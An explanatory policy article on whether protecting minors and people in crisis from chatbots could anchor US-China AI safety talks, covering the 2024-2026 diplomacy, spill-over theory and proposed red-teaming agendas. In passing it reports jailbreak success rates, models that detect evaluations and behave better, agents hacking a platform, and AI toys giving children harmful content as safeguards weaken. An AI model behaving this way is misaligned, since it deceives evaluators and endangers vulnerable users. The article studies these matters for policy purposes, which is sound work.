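# Whether protecting vulnerable users can be a basis for US-China cooperation on AI safety

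## Chatbot user protection and the official US-China talks on AI

Chatbot user protection is work to stop an AI product from harming its users, above all minors and people in distress. It has become a public concern in the United States and China for much the same reason: many people now tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and some of those people are children or are thinking about suicide. China's national rules for human-like AI services, the Interim Measures, took effect on July 15, 2026. Several US states have passed their own laws.

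In the same year, the two governments resumed official talks on AI after a gap of two years. This raises the question of whether the two rivals could share their work on protecting users, and whether doing so would make them more likely to cooperate on dangers that are harder to discuss. Neither government wants a chatbot to encourage a fourteen-year-old towards suicide, and an agreement about that seems to require them to give up less than an agreement about military AI would. But few authors have argued directly for or against this kind of cooperation. Most of the relevant arguments are about AI cooperation in general, and they do not always fit when applied to chatbots and their users.

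### What user protection covers

The most urgent part of the work covers how a chatbot detects signs of suicide or self-injury, what it replies, and when it brings in a person or a crisis service. Detection is harder than searching for a few alarming words, because the risk depends on who is asking and why. A parent who has just found an open bottle of painkillers might ask what dose is dangerous, which is an ordinary question unless it comes from somebody who has spent the past hour describing their despair.

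Companies have to check users' ages before they can apply rules for minors. They can ask for a date of birth, but a child can make one up. They can also ask for an identity document or estimate age from how a person writes. The more reliable methods tend to need more personal data, so stronger protection for children may mean less privacy for everyone. Parental controls let a parent limit hours of use, switch off certain features or receive a warning when the system detects danger.

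User protection also includes measures to limit emotional dependence. These matter most for companion chatbots, which companies design to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Such measures might include regular reminders that the companion is software, prompts to take a break after a long session, or a ban on replies that make the user feel guilty for leaving. These measures can conflict directly with a company's commercial interest, because emotionally dependent users are also loyal customers.

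Work on catastrophic risk concerns mass harm from AI, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The victims could include people who never used the product. Harm to users, by contrast, happens to one person at a time and is already happening, so researchers have real conversations to study and it is easier to agree on what counts as a failure.

For diplomacy, the most important difference is that catastrophic harm crosses borders. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists several reasons why rival states work together on strategic technology. These include managing risks that no state can manage alone, lowering the chance of unintended escalation, and pooling money and expertise for projects that one country could not afford alone, such as the International Space Station.

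None of these fits user protection very well. Each government can protect its own children from its own country's chatbots without the other's help. An app that a company in one country offers to teenagers in the other is an exception, but a politically awkward one. Each country can also afford to develop its own procedure for answering suicidal users. The case for sharing the work therefore has to rest mainly on other grounds. Each side might learn faster from the other's mistakes, or there might be carry-over, where cooperation on an easy subject makes cooperation on a harder one more likely.

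### Knowledge that costs nothing to share

Knowledge about protecting users is non-rivalrous, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less of it for another. If an American company gives a Chinese company a copy of its guide to answering people in a suicidal crisis, the American company still has the guide, and its own users are as safe as before.

A government may still object. Suppose the guide would save the American company one month of work and the Chinese company, which started later, six months. Both would benefit, but the Chinese company would also close five months of the gap between them, and it could move the freed engineers to other projects, including more powerful models. What a state gains compared with its rival is called its relative gain. A country that shares a document or piece of software still has its own copy, but it may lose some of its lead, depending on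 what it shares and who makes better use of it.

The two governments are already quarrelling over distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of another developer's model. This doesn't harm the original model, but it can reduce its developer's lead. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). China called the accusation groundless. Distillation without permission differs from voluntary sharing, but the American complaint is partly about the lead, which voluntary sharing can also shorten.

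Bucknall and colleagues describe the same worry among the risks of cooperating on AI safety. A state that leads in AI, or that others believe is leading, may hold back because cooperation could improve its rival's relative capabilities. They say the rival might apply the joint findings, or benefit from the knowledge and resources it gains access to along the way. The first risk seems small for a crisis guide, since advice on talking to a suicidal person teaches an engineer almost nothing about building a stronger model. The second is harder to dismiss, because engineers from both countries who meet to discuss why a safety filter failed may well end up discussing how the underlying model works.

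How much of this risk a government takes on depends on the form of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" when parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them independently. "Collaboration" means pursuing a shared goal together, and "cooperation" covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intent to steer AI towards good uses but set up no joint effort to do so. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes.

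The paper does not assess user protection, but the distinction between coordination and collaboration is easy to apply to it. Washington and Beijing would be coordinating if both declared that a companion chatbot must bring in a human when a user is in immediate danger, and each then enforced this in its own way. They would be collaborating if their researchers wrote a shared set of test conversations in English and Chinese and ran it on models from both countries. The declaration would reveal almost nothing to a rival, but it would also teach the two sides much less than the shared tests would.

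### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments have been more reluctant than researchers to cooperate on AI. Researchers in the two countries work together more than those in any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, but the countries' presidents did not discuss AI at a summit until 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. In May 2024 the two governments held dedicated talks on AI in Geneva and planned more.

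In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the agreement also covered keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the May 2026 newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* mentions only human control. The article also cites Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who wants to build on the agreement and considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic. The narrower reading is therefore safer. Under it, the agreement is a fairly pure case of coordination, because both states affirmed a principle and each was left to apply it at home.

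The planned follow-up to Geneva did not take place. According to the same newsletter article, the US and China held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years. Contact continued in track-two dialogues, which are meetings of scholars, former officials and company experts who do not speak for their governments.

Official talks returned to the agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed a few days later that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit and said they could begin within four to eight weeks.

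Asia Times (2026) reported that, as of July, the next summit was expected to cover the risks of frontier models (the most advanced ones) and the protection of intellectual property. Meanwhile, Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in talks to fear that Beijing was getting ahead. If China interprets offers to discuss safety this way, it could be equally suspicious of a proposal about children and chatbots.

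Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York on September 20. He told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue. According to Lim and Kok, he added that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry meant the first under the economic and trade consultations, where the two governments had now placed the subject, and was not denying that the Geneva talks had taken place.

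Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25, and both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced the AI passages from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and a Chinese State Council statement. The passages are very short and nearly identical. The countries establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by" November 2026 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text.

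The other difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text uses AI. Trump prefers the term SI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted. The Chinese wording clearly covers companion chatbots. The American wording also covers them if SI is simply a new word for AI, but if officials come to use SI in its older sense, for systems far more capable than any human being, the dialogue will have little to do with a chatbot that fails a lonely teenager.

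The visit brought no major breakthrough, the Associated Press reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), published by ABC News. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. On September 29, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to keep up exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

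Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The hour-long meeting was warm despite new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

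George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that both sides might choose "something relatively easy to start", show results and build trust that way, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). He was talking about farm trade, with soybeans as the easy subject, and he put AI among the contentious matters that are harder to advance. The reasoning behind carry-over therefore appears in commentary on the relationship, but in this case nobody had divided AI itself into easier and harder parts.

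It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of November 17, the governments had still not announced a separate date for it. A week later, five days after the presidents had met, a caption in Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for November. The caption is only weak evidence that the exchange had not happened, since an editor may have taken it from the September announcement. Officials may also have held the exchange around the summit without publicising it. The presidents can next take up the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

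### What the two governments plan to discuss

The jointly announced agenda consists of the two items from September: an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and the incident channel. Any more specific detail comes from only one side.

Neither of two descriptions Bessent has given of the talks mentions user protection. The fullest American account is his speech in New York on November 10. He said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It also expected to exchange practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the third item, a channel through which either country could promptly warn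 the other of a serious incident involving its models. In May, Bessent had described the purpose of the talks more narrowly, as stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

China's official summary named no specific areas of work, EconoTimes noted. The closest thing to a Chinese agenda is an early October commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster, titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?"). In it, a person close to the Chinese negotiators says the two sides had very little time in September and so left concrete questions for November. The commentary proposes three subjects. The first is a common classification of AI risks, beginning with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second is incident reporting, including which incidents to report, how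 quickly, and what follows if one side fails to report. The third is a wider framework for AI governance in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice. The commentary mentions deepfakes and public safety but not children or people in crisis.

They also do not appear in the proposals that Chinese scholars published around the May summit, which *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and recommends "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". User protection seems to fit that description, but Xiao's examples are exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, common terminology and communication about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes a little closer with AI-enabled fraud and deepfake detection.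 Fraud and deepfakes harm ordinary people, but the harm comes from criminals using AI, whereas user protection concerns what the product itself does to its customer.

Probably neither government refused to discuss chatbot user protection. There is no sign that either one proposed it and was turned down, and "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include it. Of the topics under discussion, pre-release testing is the most natural place to add it. Developers can test how a model answers a simulated user who hints at suicide before releasing it, and the two sides could compare methods for this test without discussing weapons or cyberattacks. This is an inference from Bessent's wording, and he may have had only dangerous capabilities in mind.

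The incident channel is a much worse fit. It is modeled on the crisis hotline, and the American proposal concerned incidents that could threaten national security. It was prompted by events like the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, by some 700 autonomous OpenAI agents. One user's death after weeks of conversation with a chatbot is a grave matter for a regulator or a court, but hardly a reason for Washington to alert Beijing the same night. A harder case would be a faulty update that made a popular model encourage self-harm in thousands of conversations across several countries. The governments have not said what qualifies as a reportable incident, so it is unclear whether that would count. Nor have they said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. Even a working line may go unanswered. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not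 reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Another difficulty is that the US Treasury and China's commerce ministry, which speak for the dialogue, do not write the rules on how chatbots treat minors. A serious exchange on that subject would need other officials, as well as companies. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the proposed alert system. Leaving companies out would matter even more for user protection, because they hold the conversations that show where a safeguard failed and would have to fix the safeguard.

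## The case for starting with user protection

Chinese scholars have suggested that China and the United States could work together to protect children from AI. Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026) just after Trump's May visit to Beijing. The article names protecting minors among the concerns that lawmakers in both countries share, along with personal data, algorithmic fairness and platform accountability. It proposes joint approaches to seven tasks and lists the protection of minors last, after tasks such as safety assessment and content labeling. Xiao treats keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear weapons as the urgent issue.

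Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua University scholar who recommended narrow, issue-specific talks, came to the subject later. In May, Xiao Qian's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) singled out cyberattacks and biological misuse and did not mention children. In September, Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), written for the American magazine Foreign Policy, sorted possible subjects into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks, and placed child protection under systemic risks, along with jobs and education. Xiao Qian thinks this may be "the least politically sensitive area" and so the easiest place for the two governments to show goodwill. But the same article calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

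Both authors who propose user protection as a subject for the talks are Chinese, and neither wants protecting children to come before every other subject. No American or third-country author appears to have proposed user protection at all. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, lists five areas for cooperation, including frontier safety, open models and methods of assessment, but not child protection. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to stay on shared technical risks such as cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. A chatbot's mishandling of a suicidal user could be called a reliability failure, though that stretches the term.

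Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), comes closest to making this case on the American side. Sheehan mentions China's strict rules for companion chatbots and argues that the United States can learn from parts of Chinese regulation but should not copy it, as much of it conflicts with American values on free speech. Americans can learn from the rules by reading them, without any talks.

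### The argument and its premises

No single author makes the whole argument for starting with user protection, but several of them supply parts of it. In its strongest form it runs:

1. The public and the government in both countries want children and people in crisis protected from harmful chatbots.
2. The knowledge needed to protect them has little military value.
3. Cooperation on it can produce visible results soon.
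4. The habits and contacts that people form while doing it can serve harder subjects.
5. Therefore the two countries should begin with user protection.

If premise 4 is false, sharing the work may still be good for children, but there is no longer a reason to do it first.

People in both countries are worried about companion chatbots. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits from families whose teenagers had died by suicide after long chatbot conversations (*What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, Tech Policy Press). The best-known case involved Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become obsessively attached to a Character.AI bot. The company had already moved to ban minors from its platform in October 2025. *China Is Worried About AI Companions* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes how Chinese officials responded to the same kind of product with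 a draft regulation on "anthropomorphic AI". According to the legal site Just Security, the final rule emphasizes minors but also protects adults by prohibiting providers from designing a service to create emotional dependence or replace real relationships.

The case is weakest for the American executive branch. Werbach argues that the Trump administration treats AI as a race to win, so it cares less about bias, privacy and misinformation unless they affect the outcome. The administration has also narrowed federal safety work towards areas where catastrophic harm could undermine national security. American pressure to protect children comes mostly from parents, courts, state legislatures and Congress, none of which sends a delegation to the talks. Both countries could also want to protect children but want different protections. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*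 (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for such overlap in policy documents from the two countries.

The claim about military value is easier to defend. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, illustrates the kind of knowledge involved. The researchers asked 19 social workers, therapists, psychologists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people to judge how chatbots responded to risky situations that such people commonly face. In interviews, the practitioners identified behavior likely to do harm and behavior that could help, and recommended improvements. The researchers also criticise many existing tests for assuming, without validation, that a refusal is the right answer. A Chinese company could use these findings immediately, but they have no obvious military use.

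Scholars who want to begin with less sensitive subjects have usually proposed something broader than user protection. Before the Geneva talks of 2024, Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, suggested that the two countries might find consensus more easily on social governance than on military security, because trust was low and AI can be used to protect or to harm. In October 2025 a group of American and Chinese experts and former officials recommended joint research on AI for healthcare, biotech and green technology, which they considered less sensitive for national security. Their recommendations appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They discussed AI in education but did not mention chatbots that harm minors. Biotech is a surprising choice, since biological misuse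 is among the dangers people cite most often in calling for AI talks. If biotech counts as less sensitive, advice on how chatbots should answer a distressed teenager should too.

The idea that results would come soon is plausible, though nobody offers much support for it. Success in preventing an AI-assisted epidemic is hard to observe, because nothing happens. With self-harm handling, two teams could run the same test conversations on their models, change the models, and run the conversations again a month later. Companies can also change these products quickly when they have to. Just Security reports that China's three leading AI companies responded to the Interim Measures by first removing custom personas, the characters that exist purely for companionship, while leaving their general assistants alone. They did so because a regulator required it, however, which is different from acting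 on a foreign partner's findings. The quick result would also be better chatbot replies, and proving that fewer people had died would take far longer, because suicide is rare and has many causes.

### How cooperation might spread to harder subjects

Several people involved in the debate favor starting small. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, recommended "selective sharing" at an event there in October. The two countries would begin with limited information about incidents and build piece by piece (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thought standards and guidelines more realistic than arms control. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) wants the two countries to explore less sensitive areas as far as they can, and believes that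 early steps on ethical principles and public-interest uses would have "important demonstrative value". None of them has children in mind. In September, Sun named AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as the two countries' shared risks (China Daily, *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks*, 2026).

The theory behind carry-over is called functionalism. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist working in Britain, set it out in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He thought that plans for a world federation failed because they asked states to give up sovereignty all at once. He proposed that states instead set up international agencies for particular needs, such as running railways or controlling disease, each with the members and powers its task required. Experts would do most of the work. He expected that as people came to rely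 on these services, borders would matter less to them and war would become harder to contemplate.

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, studied how such cooperation spreads. *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) examined the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four other countries had placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Haas found two kinds of pressure to extend cooperation, a process he called spill-over. The first was practical. Cooperation in one sector created problems that governments could solve only by cooperating in another. For example, the common market in coal worked badly while each country set its own transport rates. The second was political. Trade unions, businesses and parties, including some that had opposed the Community, found that they could benefit from the new authority and began asking it for more.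 Unlike Mitrany, Haas did not believe that experts could keep technical work separate from politics. He thought cooperation spread because people had interests in it.

Work on chatbots could create a similar practical pressure. Suppose researchers in both countries agree on a set of test conversations in which a simulated user gradually reveals suicidal thoughts. The test is of little use if the model detects it and behaves better than usual, so the researchers have to study how models detect evaluations. This is also one of the harder problems in research on loss of control, and Sheehan suggested it at the Brookings event as a suitable subject for US-China technical exchanges. A team that began by studying lonely teenagers would reach the problem without anyone having to propose talks on dangerous AI. The two subjects overlap much less in the people involved than in the testing, since a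 child psychologist who works well with a counterpart in Shanghai will not be negotiating about biological weapons.

Critics of Haas object that states keep sensitive subjects separate from the areas where they cooperate. Stanley Hoffmann argued in a 1966 essay that governments would integrate their economies but keep control of diplomacy and defense, which they considered vital and where they preferred to rely on themselves. He was writing soon after Charles de Gaulle had pulled French ministers out of European Community meetings rather than accept more majority voting. Haas later conceded a good deal to his critics, and by the mid-1970s he was calling theories of regional integration obsolescent.

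The objection is stronger for the United States and China than it was for Western Europe. The countries Haas studied were mostly military allies, and they had created a common authority that unions and businesses could lobby. A US-China exchange on chatbots would create neither an alliance nor an authority, so it would lack the political half of Haas's mechanism. Shared technical problems and some personal trust may be enough to keep a working group going, but probably not to bring in a subject that either military wants to exclude. Cold War cooperation between rivals is a closer parallel than European integration.

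The Shenzhen summit is a problem for the view that the two countries need to practice on something easy. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They had evidently not needed to cooperate on child safety first. A defender of the easy start can reply that presidents can agree on a principle quickly, as Biden and Xi did about nuclear weapons in 2024, and that the 2024 agreement did not lead to regular work between officials. If so, starting with user protection would help the two sides practice carrying out agreements more than it would help them reach agreement on hard subjects.

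### Whether the harm stays at home

Another objection to the whole argument is that these harms are domestic. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) argues that a faulty self-driving car endangers only the people near it, and that each country can deal with that through its own safety rules and liability law. Castro, vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, would reserve cooperation for dangers that cross borders, such as models that help people design biological weapons, which are "strategic safety issues, not commercial or consumer concerns". Castro does not discuss companion chatbots, but the same reasoning would seem to apply to them.

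Protecting users is a domestic matter only when the product and the user are in the same country. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, launched the companion app Talkie for users abroad and a sister app, Xingye, for users in China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out in a July policy brief that the Interim Measures apply to services in China's domestic market, so Chinese companies may offer different products and safeguards elsewhere (FDD, 2026). An American teenager on a Chinese companion app may therefore have less protection than a Chinese teenager talking to a similar character from the same company. Chinese regulators could close that gap by extending their rules to exported apps.

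Beijing's benefit from cooperating is less clear. The leading American chatbots are not officially available in mainland China, so few Chinese children need protection from them. China's main incentive would be commercial, because an app with a good safety record is easier to sell abroad. Companion apps show that the harm can cross a border, but Washington could ban a Chinese app instead of cooperating, and an administration already worried about what happens to Americans' data might prefer to.

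A ban would be far less effective against openly released models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and run, and Xiao Qian describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came to the American frontier. An American start-up can build a companion chatbot on such a model without telling anyone in China. The chatbot then inherits the model's training on how to answer a suicidal user, including any weakness in English that the Chinese developer never noticed. No government can recall the copies people have downloaded, so the best time to improve the model's behavior is before release, when only the developer can do it. English test conversations written by American clinicians would help. The start-up could still train the safeguards away. But many builders would probably keep the defaults, if only because changing them takes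 work, so better defaults would protect a good number of users.

A single AI toy can involve both countries. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, which tested several talking toys by holding conversations with them. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told researchers where to find knives and matches in a home and discussed sexual practices in detail, and its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy withdrew the bear for a safety review and resumed sales within weeks. In December PIRG reported similar sexual content from a toy rabbit made by Alilo, a Shenzhen company that advertised it as running on another OpenAI model.

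With a toy like Alilo's, the manufacturer is in China, the model's developer is in California and the child may be in Ohio. Each regulator can reach only part of the supply chain. The Kumma case nevertheless gives Castro some support, because a consumer group and an American company got the bear off the market in days without diplomacy. That worked because OpenAI could switch off the model. If the next toy runs on an openly released model, nobody outside the toy company will be able to switch it off, and American officials will need help from authorities in the company's home country.

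The US and Chinese governments have cooperated on toy safety before. In September 2007, after recalls of millions of Chinese-made toys, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission and its Chinese counterpart agreed to end the use of lead paint on toys exported to the United States. A laboratory can test paint once, before the toys ship, because the paint won't change afterward. But a talking toy that runs on an AI model can pass inspection and then behave differently after the model is updated. Inspecting it properly would mean retesting it after each update and having a contact in the other country to notify when it fails.

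## The case for using the talks on catastrophic risks and leaving user protection to each country

Product-safety agencies can warn each other about a dangerous toy without involving a president or a Treasury secretary, but official talks on AI are much harder to arrange. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls the November 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. If a year of diplomacy produces one sentence, there is a good case for using the new dialogue for dangers that neither country can manage alone and letting each country protect its own chatbot users.

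Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a pathogen can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards, whatever country it comes from. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites US government research on R1-0528, an openly released DeepSeek model from 2025. Standard jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, drew harmful responses from it 94 percent of the time, against eight percent for comparable American models. If American companies cut their figure to four percent, it would make little difference to an attacker already using the Chinese model. Newer Chinese models may do better, but *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American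 models did.

So the United States can't close this gap unless Chinese developers improve their models, and China is just as exposed to any American model that is easy to misuse.

### What the proposed agendas include

Knight and Singer published the most detailed agenda in Foreign Affairs a month before the Beijing summit. They want the two countries to discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to build safeguards against what the tests find. Much of the testing would rely on red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. The two sides could compare ways to set up red-team exercises, use other AI models in place of human attackers, and test agents that write code or browse the web on their own.

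Knight and Singer also propose talks about laboratory studies. In these studies, people with different levels of expertise work in a secure facility with an AI model's guidance, and researchers measure whether they make a dangerous compound faster or more accurately than they could from published literature alone. The countries would discuss how to secure the laboratory and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones. Neither country would share the exact prompts that get a model to misbehave, any biological or chemical knowledge that would make a model more dangerous, or anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

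Red-teaming is still an immature method, so even a general discussion of it could be worth a diplomat's time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, what a red team finds can depend heavily on who is in it, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. If an American and a Chinese laboratory tested the same model and disagreed about its dangers, they might not know whether the disagreement came from the model or from how they tested it.

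Kyle Chan of Brookings set out a shorter list before the May summit in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview with a colleague, Hass. Chan wants nonbinding guidelines for releasing advanced models, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. The guidelines would define high-risk uses and set minimum restrictions on help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. They are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", Chan's term for seeking out the least restrictive model in either country. The shared information could include prompts, outputs, patterns of behavior and the kinds of people behind them. Chan thinks neither side is likely to accept binding limits on military AI yet. The interview does not cover self-harm or the protection of minors.

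MacCarthy and Schonander adopt much of Knight and Singer's agenda but narrow it further. Their July list covers cyberattacks and weapons. It includes reliability failures, such as hallucinations and defective code, only if they could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure, so it excludes a chatbot's mishandling of a suicidal user.

MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls and Chinese access to the most capable American models out of the talks. They do not want the United States to use the talks to press China to restrict its open models, though experts from both sides could work on making such models more secure. Above all, they do not want a negotiation. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who hopes for agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in both countries. They also think it is too early for the crisis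 mechanism with agreed red lines that the industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested.

The Geneva talks of 2024 explain some of this caution. The United States sent technical experts, led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result. In July they worried that this could happen again because of a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. The two countries already struggle to match cyber experts with cyber experts, and adding user protection would make matching harder because each side would also need specialists such as child psychologists and consumer regulators.

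None of these authors proposes cooperation on user protection or argues against it, and they may never have considered it. Several of them know about China's rules for companion chatbots, though. Knight and Singer mention the proposed rules as a sign that Beijing's concern with AI is widening beyond political control of content. In their May article, MacCarthy and Schonander cite the rules among the reasons to think China might be ready for serious exchanges. Both pairs use the rules to help argue for talks with China on other subjects.

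### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains how such talks could be useful even if they never lead to an agreement, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel" (Sheehan 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*).

This argument starts from the premise that each country develops AI and acts to reduce its risks because it believes its own national security requires both, whatever the other does. The most important decisions therefore happen inside each country. Washington could drop a safety rule that depended on a Chinese promise as soon as it suspected Beijing of cheating, but that suspicion would not undermine a rule it had adopted for its own reasons.

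Exchange then helps each side get better at what it already wants to do. Sheehan's main example is testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. American researchers have more experience with this, but Sheehan thinks later breakthroughs could just as well come from China. Some tests are close to instructions for building the capability they look for, so the two sides would favor methods that improve safety much more than capability. If even that seemed too risky, they could discuss their general approach to testing without the technical details.

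Talking also gives each side a more accurate picture of the other. Sheehan argues that without information, leaders in both countries will assume the other side is ignoring safety to win, and will feel pressure to do the same. The talks do not require either side to trust the other's promises. Suppose a Chinese official says that China takes the risk of AI-designed pathogens very seriously. The Americans can't simply believe this, but they can ask who runs the tests, how often they repeat them and what happens when a model fails, and an official whose government has done this testing will be able to answer. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials made a more self-interested argument in July, saying that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

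Sheehan puts binding agreements last and treats them as a bonus. He admits that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. It also leaves a gap for the attacker who looks for the model with the weakest safeguards. If China's leaders decide to accept weak safeguards in an open model for the sake of wide adoption, better testing methods will show them more precisely how weak the safeguards are but won't change their minds.

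For user protection, however, the approach works rather well. Sheehan recommends that Americans learn from China's companion chatbot rules, which they can do without a treaty, and Chinese policy experts already borrow good ideas from the United States. A California state legislator could copy one article of the Interim Measures and ignore the rest.

But the text of a rule does not show how well it works. A legislator would also want to know how often Chinese chatbots miss a user in danger, how often they raise a false alarm, and whether teenagers get around the age checks. Companies and regulators hold most of that information, so somebody has to ask them for it. Sheehan would leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial track-two dialogues. User protection would be an obvious candidate, though Sheehan doesn't say so. The two countries could then compare their experience without using time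 set aside for dangerous capabilities.

### What a failure to cooperate would cost

If the official talks never covered children, China would still have the Interim Measures, which it wrote without American help. American families could still sue, and state legislatures could still pass laws. Each country would lose only the improvements it might have learned from the other. But if the talks on biological misuse fail, someone could exploit a weakness in one country's model to kill people in both.

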